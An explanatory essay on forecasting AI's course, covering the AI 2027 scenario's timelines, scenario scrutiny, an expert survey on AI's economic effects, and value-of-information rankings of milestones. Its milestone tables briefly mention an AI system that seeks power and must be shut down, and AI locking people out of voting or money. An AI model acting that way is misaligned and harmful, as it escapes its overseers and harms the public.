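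In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of an AI safety podcast, co-author Eli Lifland said the team had tried to write the most plausible story it could at that level of detail. On the big questions, such as misalignment and government involvement, they mostly chose what they thought most likely, but they also included details they considered improbable. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI systems have in the story. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes April 2027 as the last point in the scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Everything after that, including most of the government's response, is more speculative.

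The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the two men's medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (drafting begins) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
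| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Many readers nevertheless took 2027 for a point prediction. When newspapers reported in early 2026 that the authors had delayed their forecast, several compared the old mode with a new median. If a year given without a month means the middle of that year, as the AI Futures Project assumes in its graph, this comparison makes Kokotajlo's forecast appear to slip by about three and a half years, although his median slipped by only about two and a half. Some articles also attributed to him a model output that used Lifland's assumptions.

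The authors share the blame. They acknowledge that they hadn't reported their old medians or new mode very prominently, and Lifland told AXRP that the name contributed to readers' focus on the date. At publication, they put the warning that their medians were later than 2027 in a footnote. Until November 2025, the foreword of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* had no note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year. In a comment thread on the project's blog, a reader accused Kokotajlo of telling everyone there was a year or two left. Kokotajlo replied that AI Futures Project had always given probabilities spread over several years, and the reader answered that many others had also understood it differently.

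Choosing the most likely event at every step also produces a scenario with too few surprises. Lifland gave AXRP the example of a 3% chance each month of something very strange happening. A writer who picks the most likely event each month will never include such an event, but the chance of at least one over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar complaint in *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025). He compared the step-by-step method to the planning fallacy, the habit of scheduling a project as if nothing will go wrong, and predicted that people would look back on AI 2027 as too fast.

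One commenter under Harms's post argued that even the most likely story should contain an obstacle. Another replied that this depends on how finely one divides the stories. If there is a 20% chance of no obstacle and a 10% chance of each of eight different obstacles, "no obstacle" is the most likely single story, even though there is an 80% chance of some obstacle. Similarly, a bill can be more likely to pass on schedule than to be delayed in any particular way, even if it will probably be late.

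Writing the scenario may have distorted its authors' own forecasts, but two people aren't enough to separate that effect from other causes. Between January 2024 and publication, Lifland's median moved seven years earlier, as the experiments might lead one to expect, while Kokotajlo's moved a year later. Lifland attributes his change partly to early results from a timelines model and to AI systems' scores on a research benchmark, and partly, he thinks, to spending time with people who expected AGI sooner.

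Newer figures could cause the same confusion. The medians in the table take everything into account, including possible delays. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a later post by the project, gives forecasts that assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The difference between the two sets of figures therefore combines any change in the forecasters' views with the effect of using different assumptions.

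### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project defends detailed scenarios mainly as a way to test policies. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes *scenario scrutiny*, in which the advocate of a policy must write a plausible story where the policy makes the world better, asking at each point what happens next and whether the people and governments in the story are following their incentives. The team found a gap in its own plans this way. It wanted the US and China to agree to pause AI development, then realised that a robust agreement would need ways of checking compliance, many of which didn't exist yet. It then added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop them.

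The invented testing law would also benefit from more detail. "Require tests before deployment" leaves out the month in which the law takes effect, who runs the tests, what happens to a model that fails, and whether its developer can release it from another country. A forecaster who fills in these details may realize that the law needs a testing body first, and lower the chance of its taking effect in 2029.

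AI Futures Project treats failure to write a plausible success story for a policy as a warning sign, but doesn't think that writing one shows the policy is good. It also concedes much of the psychological objection. Writers may become more confident while still confused about the parts they skipped, anchor on one story, or overrate the likelihood of events they have imagined in detail. A story also doesn't show which of its claims the writer is sure of, because a sentence such as "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" reads awkwardly.

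The same bias could work against policies, because people who overrate what they can easily imagine will probably underrate what they can't. Lifland told AXRP that the authors tried for some time to write a good ending in which solving alignment took longer than a two- or three-month slowdown, but couldn't make the geopolitics realistic. They took this as a sign of how hard such an outcome would be. That may be right, but a few writers' failure to think of a treaty is weak evidence that a treaty is unrealistic.

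Scenarios can also widen the range of futures that people consider. A forecaster who has only thought about whether parliament will pass a testing bill may read a regress path and notice that parliament could also repeal an existing duty. Tetlock's foxes became less accurate because they raised too many probabilities without lowering others, but someone who had never considered an outcome might gain from the same exercise. To get this benefit without inflating their probabilities, forecasters need to keep the search for possibilities separate from the judgement of how likely they are.

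### Adding probability questions

Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed roughly that separation in 2020. Planners first imagine several quite different futures and work backwards from each to earlier events that would suggest the world was heading towards it. They turn these events into clusters of short-term questions with clear answers. Forecasters, who might not have thought to ask these questions themselves, then put probabilities on the answers. As the answers come in, planners learn which future is becoming more likely, and they can score the forecasts to see whether the forecasters deserve any trust.

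For an accelerate path in the invented country, the cluster might include questions about whether the ministry will publish a draft bill by June 2028, whether it will request money for a testing body in the next budget, and whether any large developer will publicly support compulsory tests. Any one answer would be weak evidence, but three early yeses would make the path considerably more credible.

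There is little evidence that combining scenarios with forecasts improves accuracy. The closest test comes from the IARPA tournament, described by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014). In the first year, the team randomly assigned forecasters to training in probability, training in scenario thinking, or no training. Both kinds of training seem to have helped, though scenario training helped somewhat less. But the scenario training also warned forecasters against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, so the result doesn't show that reading vivid scenarios helps by itself. The questions were also about world events, mostly less than a year away, rather than AI laws several years ahead.

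The 2023 workshop held by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) showed that people can turn AI scenarios into probability questions, but it had no comparison group. A proper test would randomly assign forecasters to two groups, give both the same questions, show the scenarios to only one group, and compare their scores once the outcomes are known. No such trial on AI policy seems to have been published.

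### Making the paths add up

In the meantime, forecasters can at least prevent the error that Tetlock found by checking that the probabilities of a set of paths sum to 100% when exactly one of them must happen. The set needs an "other" path for everything nobody wrote down.

Suppose the analyst in the invented country judges four stories one at a time:

| Path | Judged alone | Rescaled to 100% | Divided from the top |
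|---|---|---|---|
| Incident, then testing law | 25% | 20.8% | 18% |
| Testing law under pressure from trading partners, no incident | 20% | 16.7% | 6% |
| Other routes to a testing law | not listed | not listed | 8% |
| Hold | 48% | 40% | 44% |
| Regress | 27% | 22.5% | 24% |
| Total | 120% | 100% | 100% |

The first column is impossible because it adds up to 120%. Dividing every number by 1.2 corrects the total but leaves some of the bias. The testing law still gets 37.5%, up from 32% in the analyst's original forecast, because the analyst wrote two stories for it and one for each other outcome. In the last column, the analyst avoids this by first dividing 100% among accelerate, hold and regress, and only then dividing the 32% for a testing law among the routes to it. Adding another story about how the law might pass then takes probability only from the other routes, unless the analyst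 has learned something that justifies changing the 32%.

The "other" row needs a deliberate estimate, because people tend to forget what a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to estimate how often different problems cause a car's failure to start. People who saw a full list of causes attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major causes from the list, that share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%.

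## What do conditional forecasts reveal that unconditional ones hide?

The four forecasters who all gave the testing law 32%, but disagreed about the effect of an incident, were invented. A large survey has found similar cases among real experts. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several hundred people how AI will affect the US economy, first overall and then under three assumptions about how fast AI improves. The questions are about growth and jobs rather than laws, but a ministry drafting AI rules also needs to know what experts expect if AI improves very quickly, and an overall forecast mostly reflects futures in which it doesn't.

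### How the survey worked

The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public. Karger and colleagues usually combine the company staff and policy researchers into one group of 52 "AI experts". The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours to complete on average.

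Respondents read three scenarios for what AI can do at the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid:** AI outperforms every freelance software engineer and can shorten years of research to months or days, and robots can work in any home in the world.

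These scenarios describe what AI systems can do. A system counts as able to do a task if it is as reliable as a human professional and costs no more, even if regulation or habit stops employers from using it.

Each respondent gave a probability for each scenario and forecast each economic outcome both unconditionally and under each scenario. On the main questions, they also gave 10th and 90th percentiles, but only for the unconditional forecasts and those under the rapid scenario. The forecasts covered two horizons, 2030 and 2050, which for economic growth mean the average annual rates over 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. The survey also asked about the effects of six policies.

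### What each group expected

The groups gave these average probabilities:

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Economists thus gave 61.4% to moderate or rapid progress. Even so, their median unconditional forecast for growth was 2.5% at both horizons, barely above the 2.4% average of 2021–2025. Their median forecasts under each scenario were further apart:

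| Economists' median forecast | Unconditional | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2030 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Annual growth, 2050 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61.0% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth, 2030 | 73.2% | 72.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% |
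| Wealth held by the richest tenth, 2050 | 75.0% | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study for general readers, annual participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, and the richest tenth last held 80% of American wealth in 1939. So the economists expected large changes in the rapid scenario, but growth far below the 30% that some writers on AI have discussed.

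In the next table, the first number in each cell is the group's median unconditional forecast and the second is its median under the rapid scenario:

| Group | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 | Wealth share, 2030 | Wealth share, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2.5 → 3.7% | 3.0 → 5.3% | 61.3 → 60.0% | 59.7 → 54.0% | 72.9 → 75.0% | 75.0 → 80.1% |
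| Superforecasters | 2.5 → 3.7% | 2.5 → 4.0% | 62.0 → 59.0% | 58.2 → 54.6% | 72.1 → 74.4% | 74.5 → 75.0% |
| General public | 2.4 → 3.5% | 3.0 → 4.5% | 62.0 → 60.2% | 60.0 → 58.0% | 72.0 → 75.0% | 75.0 → 80.0% |

Economists' and AI experts' unconditional growth forecasts for 2050 differ by only half a percentage point, but their forecasts under the rapid scenario differ by 1.8 points. The abstract of Karger and colleagues' paper gives growth of around 4% under rapid progress. That figure covers both groups, so it would be inaccurate to quote it as the economists' view.

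### Why the overall forecast hides so much

Economists gave several reasons for expecting growth near the trend despite large advances in AI. The most common was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of chips and power.

The other reason is arithmetical. Weighting the economists' 2030 medians by their average probabilities gives

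0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

The rapid scenario has a weight of only 0.14, so even if economists had expected 6.6% growth in that scenario instead of 3.3%, the weighted total would have been only about 2.9%.

Some of the economists did in fact hold very different views behind similar overall forecasts. Karger and colleagues split them by whether they expected growth of at least 5% in 2030 under the rapid scenario:

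| Median participation forecast for 2030 | Unconditional | Rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 15 economists expecting growth of 5% or more under rapid progress | 60.9% | 56.6% |
| 47 economists expecting less | 61.1% | 60.0% |

The two groups' overall forecasts differ by 0.2 percentage points, but their forecasts for the rapid scenario differ by 3.4 points. In a population of about 270 million American adults, 3.4 points is roughly nine million people. An official who asked only for overall forecasts would have thought the two groups agreed.

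Expectations are also more spread out under the rapid scenario. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' answers, the standard deviation of growth in 2030 was 1.5 percentage points overall and 2.0 under rapid progress. For participation in 2050 under rapid progress, the economists' median 10th percentile was 45.5% and their median 90th percentile was 61.0%.

### Do experts disagree about AI or about the economy?

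Economists who forecast different growth rates may disagree about how fast AI will improve, or about what a given level of AI would do to the economy. A *variance decomposition* can separate the two. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and when an outcome depends on which scenario happens, it splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' means

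Suppose two scenarios are equally likely, with mean growth of 2% in one and 6% in the other, and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point in each. The variance within each scenario is 1. The overall mean is 4%, so each scenario's mean is 2 points away from it, and the variance between scenarios is 2² = 4. The total variance is 5, and 80% of it comes from not knowing which scenario will happen.

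Karger and colleagues divided each part again, into the uncertainty of individual forecasters and the disagreement between them. They first fitted a probability distribution to each respondent's percentiles. Since they had no percentiles for the slow and moderate scenarios, they merged these two and worked out the mean and variance that would make each person's unconditional and rapid answers consistent. The economists' results were:

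| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An economist's own uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| An economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

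Karger and colleagues conclude that forecasters disagree more about AI's economic effects than about how fast it will advance. In forecasts of growth in 2030, disagreement about effects accounts for 16.1% of the variance and disagreement about pace for 0.3%. The AI experts show the same pattern, and their disagreement about effects accounts for 61.7% of the variance in forecasts of participation in 2050. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree on the economics and disagree about the pace.

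Their conclusion needs some care, because economists do disagree about the pace of AI. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. For the slow scenario, the corresponding figures were 16.8% and 60%. This disagreement adds little to the variance because of how the last row is calculated:

variance of the forecasters' probabilities for rapid progress × (mean if rapid − mean if not)²

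Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented forecasters, who put the probability of rapid progress at 40% and 10%. Both expect rapid progress to raise growth a lot, and their pooled mean growth forecasts are 7.6% with it and 2.2% without it. Multiplying the variance of their probabilities (0.0225) by the squared gap between those means (about 28.7) shows that their disagreement about the probability contributes 0.65, or 11% of the total variance. For the real economists, the published shares imply a gap of only about one point. If they had expected rapid AI progress to add five points to growth, the same disagreement about its probability would have contributed 25 times as much variance. Disagreement about pace therefore matters little among people who expect AI to have modest effects but could matter much more among people who expect growth of 20%.

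Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also favours the study's conclusion, because disagreement about which of those two will happen counts as disagreement within a scenario. The effect is probably small. The economists' medians for 2030 growth in the two scenarios are 0.6 points apart, and their probabilities for the slow scenario have a standard deviation of roughly 0.3. Together these would account for about 0.3² × 0.6² ≈ 0.03 of a total variance of 2.2, or around 1.5%. If that amount were counted instead as disagreement about which scenario will happen, disagreement about effects would still be much larger.

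Better forecasts of AI capability would therefore not resolve most of the argument about jobs and growth. Even if the rapid scenario arrived, a minister's economists would still disagree about how many unemployed workers would need support, so she could not settle how much to spend just by waiting to see whether it arrives. She would learn more from evidence on how quickly companies adopt AI and whether the workers they replace find other jobs. Even that may not be enough, because the largest share of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty, which consulting more economists won't reduce. Her plans would have to work whether participation fell to 45% or stayed near 61%.

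### Do the answers add up?

Conditional and unconditional forecasts also make it possible to check a forecaster for consistency. The law of total probability has a counterpart for averages: a person's overall mean should equal the mean under each scenario, multiplied by its probability and added up. Suppose a respondent gives the three scenarios 40%, 45% and 15%, and expects mean growth of 2%, 2.6% and 4%. Her overall mean should be

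0.40 × 2.0 + 0.45 × 2.6 + 0.15 × 4.0 = 2.57%

If she gives 3.5% instead, at least one of her numbers doesn't reflect what she believes.

The survey asked for medians, which don't have to satisfy this equation exactly. But a person's overall median must lie between her lowest and highest scenario medians. Karger and colleagues checked the forecasts against both the equation and this range.

Their test of the weighted average was very lenient. They flagged an answer only if the implied forecast differed from the stated one by more than five times the stated forecast. Someone who forecast growth of 2.5% would have been flagged only if their implied forecast was above 15% or below −10%. Participation forecasts could hardly ever fail the test, because a forecast of 60% would need an implied rate above 360%.

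The range test was stricter, and it was the only one that led to exclusions. The researchers invited economists, AI experts and superforecasters to revise inconsistent answers, then dropped a respondent's forecasts for any outcome that still failed. For growth in 2030, they dropped forecasts from 3 of the 69 economists. Members of the public had no chance to revise, and 106 of the 401, about a quarter, were dropped because their overall growth forecast fell outside the range of their own scenario forecasts. The revisions and exclusions changed the group medians only slightly. For example, the economists' median forecast for 2030 growth under rapid progress went from 3.5% to 3.3%.

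The variance decomposition exposed another kind of inconsistency. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 30% chance and thinks growth in that scenario has a standard deviation of 3 points. That scenario contributes 0.3 × 3² = 2.7 to her overall variance. If her unconditional answers imply a standard deviation of 1.5 points, her overall variance is 1.5² = 2.25, so the other scenarios would have to contribute a negative amount, which is impossible. Karger and colleagues removed such answers from the decomposition. The share removed was 11% to 21% of the economists' distributions according to the main text, depending on the question, but about 6% to 16% according to an appendix table. Some of these failures may come from the fitted curves rather than the economists' beliefs.

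Group figures are harder to check. The table compares each group's stated median for growth in 2050 with the figure implied by its scenario medians and average probabilities:

| Group | Stated | Implied |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| General public | 3.0% | 2.9% |

The 0.7-point gap between the AI experts' figures doesn't show that any of them was inconsistent. Three people might all expect growth of 6% with rapid progress and 2% without it. If two of them give rapid progress a 10% chance, their overall forecast is 2.4%. If the third gives it a 70% chance, that person's forecast is 4.8%. All three are consistent, and their median overall forecast is 2.4%. But their average probability is 30%, and combining it with the median scenario forecasts gives 3.2%. To find out whether forecasters contradict themselves,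 a researcher has to check each one individually before taking any medians.

### How far to trust the numbers

Each scenario combines research, software, creative work and robotics. A respondent who expected highly capable software but clumsy robots had to choose the scenario that fitted best overall. Two economists could therefore have imagined different technologies in the "rapid" scenario, and the decomposition would have treated the resulting difference in their forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

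The scenarios also stop at 2030, while half of the forecasts are for 2050. Even under the slow scenario, a forecaster who expects AI to improve very quickly after 2030 would predict high growth for 2050. Some of the disagreement about effects in 2050 may therefore be disagreement about the pace of AI after 2030.

Most respondents thought the rapid scenario unlikely, and it's hard to imagine the economy in a scenario you don't expect. They may have relied on the historical data displayed prominently next to each question, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge may have pulled forecasts towards historical values. Respondents may also have anchored their scenario probabilities on the averages they were shown from an earlier survey of experts, which were 29.8%, 47.9% and 22.3% for the three scenarios. The economists' average for moderate progress was 47.4%. The probabilities also varied between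 samples. The median economist gave rapid progress a 10% probability in this survey but 20% in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a separate survey that used the same scenarios in February 2026.

The economists' headline forecasts also depend on a statistical correction. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, of whom 121 took part. The participating economists were less experienced and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to underrepresented economists. Without the weights, the economists' 2050 forecasts under rapid progress would have been 4.0% growth instead of 3.5%, and 58% participation instead of 55%. The correction is reasonable, but it changed the participation forecast by as much as many of the differences between groups.

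None of the forecasts for 2030 or 2050 can be checked yet. The Forecasting Research Institute expects to learn over time whose predictions were most accurate, but it will be able to check only some of them. If rapid progress doesn't happen by 2030, there will be no way to test the economists' forecast of 3.3% growth in that scenario.

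## Which milestones are worth tracking?

A ministry can't follow every event that might affect a testing law, so it has to choose which milestones to track. *Value of information* (VOI) is how much a forecaster expects the answer to one question to improve the forecast of another, measured in log score. It combines a milestone's probability and its effect on the forecast.

### Calculating the value of a milestone

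Call the forecast before the milestone resolves p, and the forecast afterwards q. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how far the forecast has moved:

KL(q, p) = q × log₂(q / p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q) / (1 − p))

It is zero if q equals p and grows as they move apart. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in *bits*, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. A milestone has two possible answers, each leading to its own q, and VOI is the average of the two divergences, weighted by how likely each answer is:

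VOI = P(C) × KL(q if C, p) + P(not C) × KL(q if not C, p)

The analyst in the invented country gives a testing law 32%, which would become 60% after an attributed incident and 20% without one. The incident has a probability of 0.3, so

VOI = 0.3 × KL(0.6, 0.32) + 0.7 × KL(0.2, 0.32) = 0.3 × 0.238 + 0.7 × 0.052 ≈ 0.108 bits

The VOI is also the analyst's expected gain in log score. Suppose the incident has happened and her probability has risen from 32% to 60%. If she announces 60%, she expects a log score of 0.6 × log₂(0.6) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4) = −0.971. If she still announces 32%, she expects 0.6 × log₂(0.32) + 0.4 × log₂(0.68) = −1.209. The difference of 0.238 equals the divergence. The gain equals the divergence for the other answer too, so the weighted average of the two gains is the VOI.

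VOI also equals the expected fall in *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain a forecast is:

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The analyst's entropy is now 0.904 bits. It would be 0.971 bits after an incident and 0.722 bits without one, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.971 + 0.7 × 0.722 = 0.797 bits. The expected fall is again 0.108 bits, allowing for rounding.

The two measures match only on average. An incident would raise the analyst's entropy, because 60% is closer to a coin toss than 32%, yet its divergence is a healthy 0.238. If no incident happens, entropy falls by 0.182 while the divergence is only 0.052. The exact relationship for a single answer is

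KL(q, p) = H(p) − H(q) + (q − p) × log₂((1 − p) / p)

The last term is 0.304 after an incident and −0.130 without one. Weighted by 0.3 and 0.7, these cancel, because the average of q has to equal p. This way of ranking AI milestones comes from *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study. A technical appendix to the study mistakenly equates the divergence after a "yes" with the fall in entropy after that answer. The error doesn't affect the study's scores, which average over both answers, but a reader could wrongly conclude that every informative answer leaves a forecaster more certain.

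A milestone can be worth at most the forecaster's starting entropy, which is the value of being told outright whether the law will exist. The incident is therefore worth 0.108 / 0.904, or about 12% of the maximum. This percentage can be compared across forecasters who start from very different probabilities. It also differs among the four invented forecasters who all gave the law a 32% chance, for whom it is 12%, 0%, 8% and 1%.

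### Comparing candidate milestones

The analyst might consider these four milestones, all of which are consistent with her overall forecast of 32%:

| Milestone | Probability | Law if yes | Law if no | Share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI disaster kills 1,000 people by the end of 2027 | 0.5% | 95% | 31.7% | 0.7% |
| A minister praises compulsory testing in a speech by the end of 2027 | 90% | 33% | 23% | 0.3% |
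| Officials attribute a serious incident to AI by the end of 2027 | 30% | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| The ministry publishes a draft bill by June 2028 | 40% | 65% | 10% | 28% |

The disaster would move the forecast by 63 percentage points, more than twice as far as the attributed incident, but its VOI is only about a sixteenth as large because in 199 cases out of 200 it doesn't happen and the analyst learns almost nothing. The speech has the opposite problem, because nearly everyone expects it. An event can also be quite likely and serious but have no value as a milestone. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, a forecaster sees a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people, but the attack wouldn't change her 3% estimate of an AI catastrophe, so its VOI is zero.

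A disaster with a low VOI score still needs a response when it happens, but everyone would notice it without a tracking system, and a government can write an emergency plan for it in advance. VOI is more useful for less obvious events, which someone has to spend time following.

The draft bill has the highest VOI, but the ministry would have to wait until mid-2028 for the answer. A milestone such as "parliament gives the bill its final vote" would have an even higher VOI but leave hardly any time to prepare. Because VOI does not reflect when an answer arrives, a planner should first decide how much notice she needs, and then compare only the milestones that would resolve early enough.

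She also can't add the scores together. An incident would make a draft bill more likely, so someone who already knows about the incident learns less from the bill than the table suggests.

### The conditional trees study

McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know whether interviews with experts could produce better milestones than the questions people already forecast online. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed three superforecasters and 21 specialists in AI and existential risk for about an hour each. The outcome they studied was AI-caused human extinction by 2100, which they defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000.

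Interviewees gave their probability of extinction, then named events, usually for 2030, 2050 and 2070, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would raise that probability a lot. This produced a *conditional tree*, a diagram in which each event leads to a new probability. The researchers offered $1,000 for ideas that led to the most valuable questions. Even so, they noticed that people tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events instead of duller, more likely ones.

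A separate team turned the ideas into 75 questions. One interviewee had suggested a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of control over some part of their lives. The team wrote a question listing five forms this could take, with numerical thresholds. For example, the question resolves "yes" if AI systems keep at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election by 2030. The team also adjusted thresholds to avoid questions with nearly certain answers.

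Eight superforecasters rated the 75 questions at about one a minute. In slower surveys, with about 20 minutes per question, seven or eight of them rated 13 of the interview questions and ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and the prediction market site Manifold. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = .025). For later questions, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

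The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge. People often forecast a question because they care about the answer for its own sake, and nobody had chosen the platform questions for what they reveal about extinction. The study shows that an expensive search for informative questions finds better ones than no search, but not that interviews beat a cheaper search, such as a prize on a forecasting site.

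The answer to the best question isn't due until 2050, and knowing it would remove only 6.34% of the uncertainty about extinction on average. The best question for 2030, about AI locking people out, would remove 3.55%, and the best platform question would remove 0.28%.

Most of that 3.55% came from one superforecaster, for whom the question was worth 25% of the maximum. The other seven averaged about 0.5%. Very unlikely milestones generally score low, and this person gave the event only a 0.5% chance. It scored high because they put extinction at 0.1%, rising to 10% if the event happened, so half of their total extinction risk (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%) came from scenarios in which it did. A 0.5% event can matter a great deal to an outcome that is five times less likely, but not to a testing law with a 32% chance.

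Without that one answer, the average for the interview questions due by 2030 would fall from about 1.2% to 0.8%, still well above the platforms' 0.1%. The ranking of the individual questions is much less certain, because McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two of them after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Tracking milestones in combination can be more informative. Seven superforecasters judged all 16 combinations of "yes" and "no" for four high-scoring questions. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction would be 10.7 times its starting value if all four events happened, and 0.3 times if none did. The starting value had risen from 0.25% in the main survey to 0.94%. Two participants had raised their estimates in the meantime, one from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues couldn't tell whether the news or the exercise itself had persuaded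 them. Tetlock's experiments on the possible futures of Canada and Japan give some reason to suspect the exercise.

### What experts and superforecasters wanted to know

Eleven experts also rated random subsets of the questions. On average they put AI-caused extinction at 16.8%. The table gives each group's mean share of maximum VOI for a selection of high-scoring questions:

| Milestone | Due by | Superforecasters | Experts |
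|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does little to reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI locks many people out of voting, money, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system that has sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
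| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap to make | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Spending on computing is high, alignment looks very hard, and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Machines match human intelligence (platform question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Superforecasters found questions about visible harm the most informative. Experts also valued those questions, but gave their highest scores to questions about whether anyone had aligned advanced AI. Only four to six experts answered each question, so some of these differences may be noise.

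Experts and superforecasters could also draw opposite conclusions from the same outcome. If no aligned AGI existed by 2070, experts would on average raise their estimate of extinction risk by half, while superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that superforecasters may have taken the absence of aligned AGI to mean that there was no AGI at all.

The experts expected their questions due after 2030 to be more informative, averaging 5.9% of the maximum, against 0.63% for those due by 2030 (p = .043). If they are right about what would change their minds, most of the useful evidence will come too late to inform the laws that parliaments are debating now.

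The study's few questions about governance scored poorly as evidence about extinction. Superforecasters' ratings gave the question about restrictions on computing power a score of 0.13%. The question about an AI race with heavy government or private spending scored 0.26% among superforecasters and 0.37% among experts. Restrictions on computing power could be much better evidence of whether a country will also require tests, so anyone forecasting AI law needs a separate ranking.

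She also needs to distinguish between kinds of AI incident, because they can move experts' forecasts in opposite directions. The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction would nearly double if AI locked people out of important services. A reader asked the Forecasting Research Institute why, since such a scare might push governments to act. The institute replied that the sample was tiny and that the type of incident might matter. In another of its studies, worried experts said they would become less worried after escalating incidents that killed many people or did great damage, mostly because they expected society to respond.

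### Milestones that would bring two people together

A ministry whose advisers disagree may want to know which event would settle the argument. *Value of discrimination* (VOD) measures how much a milestone is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. For forecasts a and b, their disagreement is

D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

One term is what the second person would gain by adopting the first person's forecast if the first person were right, and the other is the reverse. (Averaging the two terms instead of adding them halves every figure but leaves percentages unchanged.) Then

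VOD = D now − [w × D if C + (1 − w) × D if not C]

Here w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the milestone, found by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Suppose three colleagues each compare notes with the invented analyst, who gives an incident 30% and a law 60% with it and 20% without it:

| Colleague's view | Incident | Law if incident | Law if none | Law overall | D now | Expected D later | VOD |
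|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An incident is likely, with the effects the analyst expects | 80% | 60% | 20% | 52% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| An incident is likely but would matter less | 80% | 50% | 30% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Without an incident, parliament will do almost nothing | 30% | 55% | 5% | 20% | 0.11 | 0.24 | −0.13 |

The analyst and the colleague in the top row disagree only about whether an incident will happen, so finding out removes their whole disagreement. In the middle row, finding out removes about 44% of the disagreement. The colleague in the bottom row agrees with the analyst about the chance of an incident, and they should expect to disagree more once they know whether one happened. Most likely there will be no incident, and the analyst will then say 20% while the colleague says 5%.

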